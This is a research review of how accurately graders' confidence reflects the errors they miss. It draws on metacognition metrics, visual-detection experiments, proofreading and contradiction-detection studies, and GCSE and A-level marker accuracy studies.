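# How well graders' confidence tracks the errors they miss

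## What it means for a grader's confidence to be accurate

In this report, a grader is anyone who examines a finished piece of work for errors, such as a teacher marking scripts, an engineer inspecting code, a radiologist rereading another's scans, or a person deciding whether an AI system's answer is correct. A grader who finds no errors passes the item, which may still contain one the grader missed. Nobody can see the miss at that moment, but the grader can give a confidence report, which is a rating or a probability in reply to the question "how sure are you?"

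Psychologists have collected such reports since the nineteenth century. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to the statistics of confidence, quote an early researcher, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy go together on the whole but that confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy. Later research has mostly agreed. How unreliable it is depends on what one takes the grader to be sure about, and on which kind of accuracy one wants from the report. (People can also rate their confidence in work they have just done themselves. The same measures apply, but that is a different judgement from passing somebody else's work.)

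### Two questions behind "how sure are you?"

Suppose a grader passes an answer and reports being 95% sure. This might mean that the answer has a 95% chance of being right, or that the grader would have caught an error 95% of the time if there had been one. People easily confuse these two meanings, including in studies, but the two probabilities can be very different.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The grader catches 60 of them and rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones.

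| | Answer wrong | Answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rejects | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Grader passes | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The grader's detection rate, the share of errors it finds, is 60%. Its residual error rate, the share of passed answers that are still wrong, is 40 out of 895, or about 4.5%. If the grader reports 95.5% confidence in every answer it passes, its confidence is accurate for those answers, even though it missed 40% of the errors.

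What connects the two figures is the base rate, the share of answers that were wrong before anyone looked. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *w* for the share of good answers that the grader wrongly rejects:

residual error rate = *b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *w*)]

For a grader of fixed skill, the residual error rate depends on how many answers in the pile are wrong. It falls to about 0.4% if 1% are wrong and rises to about 30% if half are. A grader who passes everything without reading it would be right 90% of the time in the original pile, so saying "90% sure" would be accurate.

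The formula also shows that when errors are rare, a grader's confidence in passes can look nearly right even if the grader is badly wrong about how many errors get through. Suppose the grader in the table believes its detection rate is 95% when it is really 60%, but is right about everything else and calculates correctly. It will report being 99.4% sure of each pass, when the true figure is 95.5%, a difference of only about four percentage points. If half the answers were wrong, the same false belief would lead it to report 95% when the true figure is 70%. Asking graders directly about their detection rate avoids this problem, as researchers do when they have software inspectors estimate what share of the defects they found.

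### Calibration, overconfidence and resolution

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgements that turn out right at that level of confidence. Of all the passes that a grader calls 80% sure, 80% should be correct. Overconfidence is cruder, a single difference between two averages:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of judgements that are right

This can come out at zero for someone with poor calibration, because excess confidence on some items cancels a shortage on others.

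Resolution is how well a grader's confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. A grader who reports 95.5% confidence after every pass, when 855 passes are right and 40 are wrong, has perfect calibration but no resolution, because the confidence is the same for both groups.

A common score that mixes these properties is the Brier score. Let *p* be the stated probability that a judgement is right, and let *c* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² over all judgements, so lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25. Fleming and Lau set out how it splits into three parts:

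Brier score = *O* + *C* − *R*

- *O* = *c̄*(1 − *c̄*), where *c̄* is the overall share of right judgements. It depends only on how often the person is right.
- *C* = (1/*N*) Σ *Nⱼ*(*pⱼ* − *c̄ⱼ*)², the calibration term. For each level of confidence *j*, it takes the gap between the stated probability *pⱼ* and the share actually right, *c̄ⱼ*, squares it, and weights it by the number of judgements *Nⱼ* at that level.
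- *R* = (1/*N*) Σ *Nⱼ*(*c̄ⱼ* − *c̄*)², the resolution term. It grows as the levels of confidence differ more in how often they are right.

For the constant "95.5%" grader, *C* and *R* are both zero and the Brier score on the passes is 0.043. A hypothetical second grader has the same 895 passes and the same 40 misses, but says "99%" on 700 passes, 7 of them wrong, and "83%" on the other 195, 33 of them wrong. This grader is also well calibrated. Its Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.038, because better resolution changes the score little when errors are rare. But rechecking only the 195 doubtful passes would cover 22% of the passes and find 33 of the 40 missed errors, so resolution is the property that matters for routing, the choice of which items get a second review.

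The area under the curve measures this much better. For each confidence level, the curve plots the share of right judgements at or above that level against the share of wrong judgements at or above it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right judgement has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing at random would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The constant grader scores 0.5 and the colleague scores 0.82.

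Because the area ignores the average level of confidence, a person can score very well on it and still be very overconfident. Fleming and Lau describe a hypothetical person who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right, and who reports 90% confidence on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one. Her mean confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, yet her confidence ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Level and separation should be measured separately because, as *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* points out, people can choose to use the high or the low end of a scale, and that choice should not count as a difference in ability.

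*The future of metacognition research* notes that the area also depends on how well people do the underlying task, so the same person will seem to have better insight on easy items. A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. It estimates how well an ideal judge would have to tell the two kinds of item apart to produce the observed confidence ratings, which can then be compared with how well the person actually told them apart (d′). A ratio of meta-d′ to d′ of 0.7 means that the confidence ratings did not reflect 30% of the evidence behind the decisions.

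The way a study records confidence limits what it can claim. Ratings such as "4 out of 5" can show resolution, but their calibration can't be tested because a 4 doesn't correspond to any particular frequency of being correct. A study that collects only a single overall self-rating ("how good are you at finding errors?") can't separate a habit of rating oneself highly from an inability to tell good judgements from bad ones, because that requires confidence ratings for individual items.

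### Why "I found nothing" is a judgement about absence

A grader who rejects an answer can usually point to a specific error, such as a wrong sign or a misquoted date. Passing an answer rests instead on having looked for errors and found none, and on the belief that the search would have found any that were there.

Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that most judgements of absence have this form. The example there is a shopper hunting for a durian, a fruit with a famously strong smell. The shopper smells nothing and concludes that the shop has none, then wonders about a blocked nose and sniffs a mandarin to check. The mandarin carries no information about the shop's stock. It only shows that the shopper's nose works, and yet the shopper is right to be surer afterwards that there are no durians. (Researchers who plant known errors in a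 document are handing out mandarins. A grader who finds most of the planted ones has learned something about their own detection rate.)

The belief about oneself affects the judgment, and it can be wrong. Mazor describes memory experiments by Strack and colleagues in which people had to say whether words were new or had appeared on a list they had studied. The experimenters led one group to believe that common words are easier to remember, and another group to believe the opposite. People in the first group became more likely to call common words "new", apparently reasoning that they would have remembered them. The other group showed the reverse pattern. If passes work the same way, then anything that raises graders' opinion of their ability to spot errors, such as long experience or a helpful tool, could make them surer of their passes without helping them catch more errors, though this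 would have to be measured.

### Experiments on "present" and "absent"

Vision researchers have used controlled experiments to compare how confident people are that something is present with how confident they are that it is absent. In *The subjective experience of object recognition*, Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 46 people who looked at briefly shown, hard-to-see photographs. In a detection task, people said whether a picture contained an animal. Half the pictures did, and the rest contained only scrambled texture. In a categorisation task, every picture contained an animal, and people said whether it belonged to a named category, such as cats. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers kept adjusting the difficulty so that people got about 73% or 74% right in both tasks.

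When accuracy was equal, confidence separated right from wrong answers better in categorisation than in detection. The difference came from "no" answers, for which the area under the curve was 0.09 higher in categorisation. For "yes" answers, the gap was a negligible 0.01. The gap in "no" answers arose because people were less sure when they correctly said "no animal" than when they correctly said "not a cat". The researchers suggest that someone who says "not a cat" has often seen a fish, which is positive evidence, whereas someone who says "no animal" has only a lack of evidence.

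This suggests that passes also differ in the evidence behind them, though this is an extrapolation. A marker who recomputes a sum and gets the same total has direct evidence that the answer is right, whereas one who reads an essay and notices nothing wrong has only failed to find an error.

*Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli* (Mazor, Friston and Fleming, 2020) reports a comparable test on 35 people in a brain scanner. On each trial, they saw a patch of visual noise for 33 milliseconds. In some blocks they said whether a striped pattern was hidden in the noise, and in others they said which way the stripes tilted. Accuracy was 75% on the first task and 76% on the second. They also rated their confidence, and earned a bonus for being confident when right and doubtful when wrong.

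People gave the top confidence rating to 46% of their "present" answers and 26% of their "absent" ones. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well after "absent". Compared with the tilt task, which served as a baseline, this resolution was clearly lower for "absent" answers, while the apparent gain for "present" answers was not statistically significant. In one proposed model, people ask themselves, "given how well I was paying attention, would I have missed it?" This model fitted only some of the brain data, and neither of its two rivals fitted all of it.

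A simpler explanation for the behaviour may be the right one. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, point out that when a target is present, the impression it makes varies from faint to unmistakable across trials. When no target is present, the impressions are all similarly weak. People can therefore have overwhelming evidence for answering "present" but almost never for answering "absent", which would explain the behaviour without any special reasoning about absence. Under either explanation, graders face a similar practical problem, because some errors are obvious but the absence of errors never is.

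Whether confidence tracks a miss also seems to depend on what caused it. Kellij and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Kanai, Walsh and Tseng made targets hard to detect in six ways. People's confidence distinguished misses from true absences when the misses came from overloaded or divided attention, but not when the signal was weak or masked. In their own experiment, with 35 students, Kellij and colleagues again found better resolution for "absent" answers when attention was the limiting factor, although the result only just reached statistical significance. This suggests that readers who know their mind wandered have a usable warning that they may have missed an error, while readers to whom the error never looked wrong do not.

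The asymmetry extends less far than Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021) predicted in *Stage 2 Registered Report*. After committing to their predictions, they ran six online experiments, each with over a hundred people, using pairs of shapes that differ by a feature, such as O and Q, which is an O with a tail. In all four experiments on the presence or absence of a visible feature, people were less confident when they reported the version without it. Resolution was slightly better for Q than for O, but participants' response tendencies could account for the difference. Contrary to the prediction, resolution was worse for C than for O. Lower confidence about absence is therefore fairly widespread, but poorer resolution is well supported only when the whole object is missing.

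### What this implies for expert checking

The laboratory task closest to a grader's pass comes from Men and Schütz (2025), *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, in which students searched a disc of noise for a tiny, faint target. They had 800 milliseconds, enough for two or three glances, so they could not cover the whole area. Each trial had two such searches. The students answered "present" or "absent" for each, then chose which of the two answers they felt surer about.

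When one answer was right and the other wrong, participants picked the right one 57% of the time. They did so 71% of the time when choosing between a target they had found and one they had missed, but only 52% of the time when choosing between a correct "absent" and a miss, which was not distinguishable from chance. In the second case, both answers were "I found nothing", and participants' confidence gave almost no indication of which one was wrong.

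Someone deciding which passed items to recheck needs a resolution figure for the passes alone. Resolution over all judgements can look respectable merely because graders are surer of the errors they found than of the items they passed.

The students were not choosing at random, though. When they had answered "absent" twice, they tended to trust their search of the smaller disc, reasonably, since they missed fewer targets there. A grader could likewise be less sure of a long script than of a short one. Knowing which items are hard can help, even if it doesn't tell graders when they have missed something.

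Applying these results to professionals requires caution. The students were right only 61% of the time at the standard disc size, so they had little evidence on which to base their confidence. The target was present about half the time in all the main detection experiments above, whereas a working grader may see errors in a few items per hundred. Experts also have minutes to look, can go back, and know what typical errors look like.

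Still, some expert misses do resemble the students'. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) cites eye-tracking work in which radiologists never looked directly at roughly a third of the lung nodules they missed. For mammograms, *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* gives estimates that 24% to 36% of missed lesions lay in areas the radiologist had not searched, and reports that radiologists inspect only about half of an image before concluding that nothing is there. Drew and Williams took this as a sign that searchers keep a poor record of where they have looked, but found that showing them where they had looked didn't help.

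The analogy is weaker for the remaining misses, which are the majority. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the three traditional categories of radiologists' misses, which are thought to be about equally common: the eyes never reach the target, they land on it for less than about half a second, or the radiologist studies it at length and still does not report it. The third kind is hardly a judgement about absence, because the radiologist has seen the target and decided that it is harmless. Similarly, a marker may read a false date and take it for the true one. That marker has what feels like positive evidence that the answer is right, and may well be as confident as if it really were right.

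## Readers and proofreaders who do not notice errors

Reading is one of the easier tasks for comparing confidence with missed errors, because researchers can plant errors in a text and count the ones that readers miss. In most of these experiments, readers judged text that somebody else had written, but researchers rarely asked them how sure they were that it was free of errors. They asked how well the readers had understood the text, or how good a job they thought they had done, and people can answer those questions without thinking about the errors they might have missed.

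### The illusion of knowing

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. They warned the students that a text might contain contradictions and told them to look for them. An experimenter read a practice text aloud and pointed out two contradictions in it. The students then worked at their own pace, and after each text they rated how well they had understood it, from 1 to 4.

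Two of each student's three texts contained a contradiction, always between the last two sentences. In the politics text, one sentence attributed erratic changes in people's opinions to public confusion, and the next attributed the stability of those opinions to the same confusion. Students who noticed a contradiction had to write down the numbers of the two sentences and explain how they conflicted. If a student missed the contradiction and still gave a rating of 3 or 4, the researchers counted this as an "illusion of knowing".

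They varied how much the students read and how the last sentence was worded. Half the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. In the "given" version of the last sentence, the contradictory words referred back to something the reader was supposed to know already ("this stability"). In the "new" version, they came at the end of the sentence as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

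| Length of text | Wording of the contradiction | Missed it | Missed it and reported good understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 5 of 47 | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 15 of 47 | 7 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 17 of 47 | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 of 47 | 24 (51%) |

So in the hardest condition, half of the students missed a contradiction between neighbouring sentences, which they had instructions to look for, and reported that they had understood the text. (Glenberg and colleagues also give 51% as the highest share of contradictions missed, but their counts put that at 62%.)

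They attribute the misses to the way readers try to connect each sentence to what they have read so far. Readers run into the clash when a phrase refers back to something, because they look for what it refers to, but if the phrase is presented as new, they just add it to what they have read. Introductory paragraphs give readers more places to attach a sentence, many of which don't reveal the problem.

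Glenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the readers felt confident. They propose that readers assume by default that they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term. This assumption saves readers the effort of stopping to check their understanding, and it is usually reasonable. But a contradiction they don't notice gives them no reason to question their understanding, so they continue to assume they understand the text.

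The researchers also checked other explanations. Students with longer texts did not seem to have become stricter about what to call a contradiction, since they were no less likely to report a false one at the end of a text that had none (19% did, against 15% with short texts). Nor did the illusions come from a separate group of careless students. The numbers who had none, one or two illusions were close to what chance would produce if everyone reading texts of that length were equally prone to them. Readers also do not seem to notice the contradiction and explain it away. In an earlier, unpublished study with a 1,600-word text, the researchers interviewed the readers afterwards and found nobody who had done so, although 95% had said they were confident that they understood the contradictory passage.

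A high rate of illusions could still arise simply because most students rated everything highly. The published counts can be used to check whether students gave higher ratings when they had found the contradiction. They gave a 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they had found it and in 68% of the cases where they had missed it. The area under the curve is about 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, with about 0.69 for the one-paragraph texts and 0.53 for the three-paragraph ones. These figures are rough because each student contributed two readings and the short texts produced only 20 misses. Rereading every text that a student rated 1 or 2 would have covered 24% of the texts and recovered 32% of the missed contradictions, only a little better than picking texts at random.

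The readers may have known more than their ratings show. A student who has just found a contradiction has some reason to say that the text was hard to understand, which would lower the ratings for contradictions that students caught. Asking "how sure are you that there was no contradiction?" might have given a better separation.

### Self-ratings that ignore omissions

In a 2005 paper, *What you don't know*, Deanna Caputo and David Dunning tested more directly whether people take their misses into account. They studied errors of omission, meaning solutions or flaws that a person could have found but didn't. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011), a review of research on people's ignorance of their own ignorance, describes several of the experiments.

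In one of Caputo and Dunning's studies, people played Boggle, in which players look for words in a four-by-four grid of letters. They had three minutes for each of three grids, and some people's grids contained many more words than other people's. They then rated their ability and their performance, and rated themselves again after the researchers told them how many words they had missed. Caputo and Dunning calculated how much weight each rating gave to the number of words found and the number missed. A positive weight means that people who found (or missed) more words rated themselves higher.

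| Self-rating | Weight on words found | Weight on words missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, before being told | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Performance, before being told | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Ability, after being told | 0.59 | −0.29 |
| Performance, after being told | 0.36 | −0.23 |

Before they knew the totals, people gave themselves credit for the words they had found but did not account for the ones they had missed. They thought they had missed 18 words on average, when they had actually missed 154. People who guessed that they had missed more had not actually missed more (the correlation was −0.15, not significantly different from zero). Once they learned the totals, those who had missed more gave themselves lower ratings, though the effect on performance ratings was only marginally significant. This suggests that people were using the number of missed words, and not just feeling discouraged by a long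 list of them.

In a later experiment, people also bet less money on beating another student at Boggle after the researchers pointed out their omissions.

Boggle is quite different from grading, because the players were judging how well they had produced answers, and few people have any idea how many words a grid contains. In an experiment closer to grading, Caputo and Dunning emailed psychology graduate students across the United States and asked them to criticise the methods of four studies. The researchers had put flaws into the studies, more for some students than for others. When the students rated how well they had done, they gave no weight to the number of flaws they had missed. After learning what those flaws were, they lowered their ratings of their skill in research methods, except for the skills they used in their own research. Dunning doesn't say whether that exception was justified.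 The students may have been better at the methods they used every day, or they may have protected the part of their self-image they cared about most.

Caputo and Dunning found much the same with other materials. Jarrett (2005) reports in *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns*, written for the British Psychological Society, that they also had students look for an artist's name hidden in his pictures and for grammatical errors in a passage of text. Across the tasks, students rated themselves far more accurately after seeing what they had missed.

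These were all overall ratings, so they don't show whether people would have been less sure of the particular passages or studies in which they missed something.

### Proofreaders' estimates of their own accuracy

There is little direct evidence from proofreading. In the most useful experiment, Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016, *Metacognition and proofreading*) asked people to estimate their own detection rate.

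The participants were 31 students and 31 older adults with an average age of 78. Each proofread two passages of about 240 words, taken mostly from Wikipedia, with 16 errors deliberately added to each. They had three minutes per passage to circle the errors, without correcting them. Before each passage they predicted what percentage of the errors they would find, and afterwards they estimated what percentage they had found.

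On average, the students predicted they would find 65% of the errors, found 53%, and afterwards estimated they had found 66%. They were overconfident by about 12 percentage points, and neither doing the task nor working through a second passage corrected this. Age made no difference to accuracy or overconfidence. In a follow-up, 31 more students read on a screen. They found fewer errors than the students working on paper, but their estimates were no more or less accurate.

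The average gap of 12 points understates how far off individual estimates were. Hargis and colleagues also report that people's estimates differed from their scores by about 21 points on average, apparently counting misjudgements in both directions, so some people must have underestimated themselves. The paper doesn't report whether the people who gave higher estimates found more errors, so we can't tell from it whether an editor should trust a confident proofreader over a doubtful one. It also doesn't show whether proofreaders felt less sure of the sentences in which they had missed an error, because nobody rated individual sentences.

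In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, students writing with the help of AI caught 54% of the errors that the researchers had planted. The share they caught was unrelated to how satisfied they were with their work. It was also unrelated to how they rated the work's quality, after controlling for ability and task version. Those quality ratings did correlate weakly (0.10) with how well the students had written. But as the paper points out, being satisfied with an essay is different from being sure that one has caught its errors. Students might have admitted to doubts about whether they had caught the errors if anyone had asked.

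People often say that their own writing is the hardest to proofread, but familiarity could plausibly hurt or help. Writers who know what comes next may read what they meant instead of what is on the page, but they may also quickly spot a word they would never have used. There is experimental support for both effects. However, the experiments measured how many errors writers find, not how many they think they have found, so whether writers are overconfident about their own clean-looking drafts remains largely untested.

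### Why a missed error leaves no trace

The results above have a common explanation. Readers remember the errors they find and count them when judging how well they did, but a sentence with a missed error seems as fine as a correct one, so it gives them no reason to lower their estimate. With every sentence that seems fine, they face the problem of judging that something is absent.

The arithmetic shows what information is missing. If a text contains *N* errors and a reader's detection rate is *d*, then on average the reader finds *F* = *Nd* of them and misses

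*M* = *F*(1 − *d*)/*d*

The reader knows only *F*. Eight errors found could mean that the text had nine and the reader did very well, or that it had sixteen and the reader missed half. A typical participant in the proofreading experiment found about 8.5 errors and believed that this was 66% of them, which implies about 4.5 misses. The true number was about 7.5. (Two people who proofread the same text separately can compare what they found to estimate *N*, a method that software inspectors use.)

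The formula also implies that, for a reader with a given detection rate, finding more errors means that more probably remain, because the text probably had more to begin with. Yet in the Boggle experiment, people who found more words rated themselves higher, and a proofreader who has circled a dozen mistakes may well feel that the text is now in good shape.

One objection is that people can allow for missed errors even when they don't sense that they missed any. Anyone who has spotted a typo in an email they already sent knows that proofreaders miss things. A sensible reader could use that knowledge to estimate "I usually catch about half", however the text seemed to them.

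People do allow for some of the errors they miss. Hargis and colleagues' proofreaders expected to miss about 35% of the errors and missed 47%, so they had allowed for roughly three-quarters of their misses. The Boggle players allowed for only 18 of the 154 words they missed, or about an eighth. Most adults have proofread something and later learned what they missed, while hardly anyone has counted all the words in a grid of letters, so general knowledge seems to help where people have had a chance to acquire it. But even the proofreaders' estimates didn't change after they read the passages, which is what one would expect if the estimates came from general knowledge alone.

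To help readers choose which texts to recheck, general knowledge must also make them less sure of some texts than of others. Knowing what makes errors hard to find could do this. In the proofreading experiment, people found about 71% of the misspellings in short words (such as "bilt") but only 38% of the mistakes in verbs (such as "females tends"), so someone who knew this could be less sure of a passage full of complicated sentences.

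The evidence suggests that readers may not make such adjustments. In Glenberg and colleagues' experiment, students missed 21% of the contradictions in one-paragraph texts and 49% in three-paragraph texts. If they had known that longer texts were riskier and taken this into account, their ratings should have fallen. Instead, the share of ratings at 3 or 4 rose slightly, from 71% to 80%. The introductory paragraphs may have helped students understand the topic, which would make the higher ratings fair answers to the question they were asked, but even more misleading as a guide to where they missed contradictions.

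Students who missed an error were sometimes less confident than those who found it. With the one-paragraph texts, students who had missed the contradiction gave high ratings half the time, compared with 77% for those who had found it. Some may have sensed that the ending was odd without working out why. Others may have known that they were tired or had not followed the argument, which would fit the laboratory finding that people have some warning of the misses caused by poor attention. With the longer texts, the difference between students who missed the contradiction and those who found it nearly disappeared.

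### Whether knowing more helps

People can miss an error because they don't notice it or because they don't know it is one. In proofreading, the first cause seems to be much more common. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people missed 39% of the errors in unmarked passages, but when the researchers marked the errors and asked for corrections, people got only 7% wrong. The readers could therefore have corrected most of the errors they missed, and presumably would have recognised them if someone had pointed them out.

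Other kinds of checking depend more on knowledge. Dunning describes a study by Watts, Rush and Wright in which first-year nursing students were filmed dressing a wound and then watched the video with an instructor. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the mistakes with gloves but only 15% of those with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solutions. Watching the video again more carefully would probably not have helped much, because a student who doesn't know the rule about swabs sees nothing wrong.

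More training should reduce misses of that second kind. It is less clear whether it also makes people better at judging what they have missed. In Glenberg and Epstein's *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both subjects, rated how confident they were that they could tell correct from incorrect inferences about each text, and then took a test. Within a subject, the confidence of students with more training was worse at predicting which texts they would do well on. (The paper calls this calibration, but it measured the association between confidence and performance, which is closer to resolution.) Across the two subjects, however, the students' confidence tracked their results well. They may have known which subject they were good at and based their confidence in each text on that, even when they had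 misunderstood the text.

*Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) reports that researchers cited this result for almost twenty years as evidence that experts judge their own understanding less accurately than novices do. The result came from students who had taken more or fewer courses, which is weak evidence for a claim about experts. Later work by Han and Dunning, described in the Templeton Foundation's *The overconfidence game*, supports a narrower claim. Experts were rightly confident about the questions they answered correctly, but they were at least as confident as non-experts on the questions they got wrong. These people were answering questions, not checking anybody's work. If the same holds for graders, experts would pass work with fewer missed errors, but would be no less confident than non-experts when they did miss one.

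## Examination markers rating their own accuracy

Exam boards can give experienced and inexperienced people the same answers to mark, so marking is a good way to test whether experts are overconfident in their work. A marker can miss an error by giving credit for a wrong answer, or can refuse credit for a right one. The marking studies here count both as inaccuracy.

### Experts and graduates in maths and physics

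In *A magabiztosság és a teljesítménybecslés pontosságának kutatása az angol GCSE vizsgák értékelőinél*, Nádas and Suto (2007) of the exam board Cambridge Assessment studied markers of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. For each of two subjects, maths and physics, they recruited six experts, who had taught the subject and marked the exam before, and six graduates, who knew the subject but had done neither. A Principal Examiner, the senior examiner in charge of a paper, led each group, and the researchers treated that person's marks as correct.

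Everyone first marked a practice sample at home, with 15 pupils' responses to each question. They then went to a standardisation meeting, where the Principal Examiner gave them feedback, and afterwards marked a main sample of 50 responses to each question. The main sample had 1,000 responses in maths, from 20 questions, and 650 in physics, from 13 questions.

The markers rated their own accuracy on the practice sample before and after the meeting, and on the main sample once they had finished it. The scale ran from 1 ("very inaccurately") to 5 ("very accurately"), with "no idea" in the middle. Each rating covered a whole sample, so nobody said how sure they were about a particular response or question.

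Experts and graduates were about equally accurate. On the main sample, they differed significantly on one of the 20 maths questions and two of the 13 physics questions, and the differences were small. But the experts were more confident in maths, rating themselves about 4.7 on average. The graduates started at 3.2 and rose to 4.2 after the main sample, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. In physics, the two groups never differed significantly in confidence.

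In maths, the experts were more confident than the graduates but hardly more accurate. This doesn't show that the experts were overconfident, because "very accurately" doesn't correspond to a particular percentage and the graduates may have underrated themselves. Some of the graduates' later rise in confidence was probably justified, because the meeting improved their marking more than the experts'.

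The researchers also checked whether the more confident markers within each group were the more accurate ones:

| Group | Practice sample, rated before the meeting | Practice sample, rated after the meeting | Main sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths experts | −0.46 | −0.29 | −0.47 |
| Maths graduates | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Physics experts | not significant | not significant | 0.83 |
| Physics graduates | not significant | −0.81 | not significant |

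In maths, no correlation between markers' confidence and their accuracy was statistically significant. In physics, the more confident experts marked the main sample more accurately, but the more confident graduates marked the practice sample less accurately. The graduates' result is odd because it appeared in the ratings they gave after the meeting, when they had just heard the correct marks.

### How little six people can show

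With six people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation between confidence and accuracy were 0.5, which would be quite useful to an exam board, fewer than one in five studies of this size would detect it. The 95% confidence interval for the maths experts' −0.47 runs from about −0.93 to 0.55, so their confidence could have been badly misleading or fairly informative. The interval for the physics experts' 0.83 runs from 0.06 to 0.98.

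The ratings also varied very little. If six people average 4.7 on a five-point scale, only one or two of them can have given less than the top rating. The correlation then depends mostly on how accurately those one or two happened to mark.

The two physics results could also be due to chance, because there were 36 correlations across four groups, three questionnaires and three measures of accuracy. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy and the tests were independent, about two of the 36 would be significant on average, and the chance of at least one would be 84%. The tests weren't independent, because a marker who often agrees with the Principal Examiner will usually also have a small average difference from the Principal Examiner's marks. Using one measure of accuracy leaves 12 tests, but the chance of at least one false positive is still 46%, and the chance of two or more is 12%.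 To keep the overall risk at 5% across 12 tests, a group of six would need a correlation of about 0.95, and neither physics result is that strong. The two results also point in opposite directions, which is another reason to suspect chance.

In *The 'Marking Expertise' projects*, a summary of the same project, Suto and Nadas conclude that a marker's self-confidence is "generally a poor predictor of accuracy". That may well be true, but the data would look much the same if confidence were a moderately good predictor.

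Standardisation meetings often concentrate on the questions that examiners think they marked badly. Nádas and Suto argue that examiners, especially in maths, can't tell which questions they marked badly, but their design can't support this conclusion because they never asked about individual questions. A marker who is bad at comparing herself with other markers may still know which questions gave her trouble.

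There is some evidence that examiners know which questions are likely to be marked inaccurately. In another part of the project, the two Principal Examiners rated how hard each question was to mark, and in both subjects these ratings were among the features that helped to predict markers' accuracy. This isn't a clean test, because the Principal Examiners' own marks defined accuracy. Still, it suggests that examiners could be asked which questions are risky as well as how well the marking went.

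Nádas and Suto planned a larger study of more than eighty people marking biology and business studies, with longer questionnaires about the markers' views of their own performance. The biology results appeared in Suto and Nádas (2008), *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, which covers accuracy but not confidence. This time the groups did differ in accuracy. On average, experienced examiners matched the Principal Examiner's mark on 94% of responses, teachers on 92%, biology graduates on 89%, other graduates on 88% and people without a degree on 87%. Nearly all the difference came from the 10 questions that needed more complex judgement, since everyone marked the 13 simple ones almost perfectly. If the less accurate groups had also been less confident, that would have been much better evidence of self-knowledge than anything in the maths and physics data.

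In models of the biology marking, a marker's level of education predicted accuracy better than teaching or marking experience did. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* likewise found that 97 examiners marking GCSE English were no more accurate overall than 262 trainee teachers and undergraduates, although the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. If long experience makes markers more confident, as it seems to have done in maths, an exam board that trusted the most confident markers would often just be trusting the most experienced ones.

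### The Principal Examiner's mark as the standard of truth

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with one senior person. Exam boards use the same standard for routine checks. They mix "seed" scripts, which senior examiners have already marked, into a marker's ordinary work and compare the marks. The marker doesn't know which scripts are seeds, so the board can measure accuracy directly, without asking markers how confident they are. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* notes that this monitoring assumes the senior mark is absolutely correct.

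Assuming that each response has one correct mark is harmless for a sum or a one-word answer, but it may not be for an essay. *Marking consistency metrics*, which uses data from seed scripts, acknowledges that some responses may have more than one legitimate mark.

An imperfect standard makes confidence look less informative than it is. Suppose a marker disagrees with the Principal Examiner on 60 of 1,000 responses. The marker is wrong on 30 of them, and both marks are defensible on the other 30. Suppose the marker also has perfect insight, so she doubts her marks on the 30 real errors and is confident about everything else. If the Principal Examiner's marks are the standard, all 60 disagreements count as errors. The marker was confident about half of them, so the area under the curve falls from 1 to 0.75. A real marker with weaker insight could appear to have almost none.

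### Confidence in judgements about single scripts

Another Cambridge Assessment study, *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?* (Gill and Bramley, 2008), did collect a confidence rating for every judgement. The researchers gave senior examiners pairs of A-level scripts in History or Physics with the marks removed. (A-levels are the exams that pupils take at about 18.) The scripts in each pair were 2 to 16 marks apart. Without re-marking them, the examiners said what grade each script deserved and which was better, and rated their confidence in each judgement as "not", "fairly" or "very" confident. Five examiners judged 450 pairs in Physics and six judged 413 in History. The researchers took the original marks and grades as correct.

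The examiners chose the better script 78% of the time in Physics and 66% in History. They were much worse at grading, giving the original grade to only 25% of the Physics scripts and 39% of the History scripts, even though most of them had helped to set the grade boundaries.

The table shows how often the markers were right at each level of confidence. The last column is an estimate of the area under the curve, calculated from the published percentages, counts and average ratings.

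| Judgement | Not confident | Fairly confident | Very confident | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better script, History | 48.0% | 60.5% | 74.6% | 0.61 |
| Better script, Physics | 69.6% | 73.0% | 87.9% | 0.62 |
| Grade, History | 23.3% | 33.8% | 52.0% | 0.61 |
| Grade, Physics | 25.3% | 19.5% | 70.4% | 0.54 |

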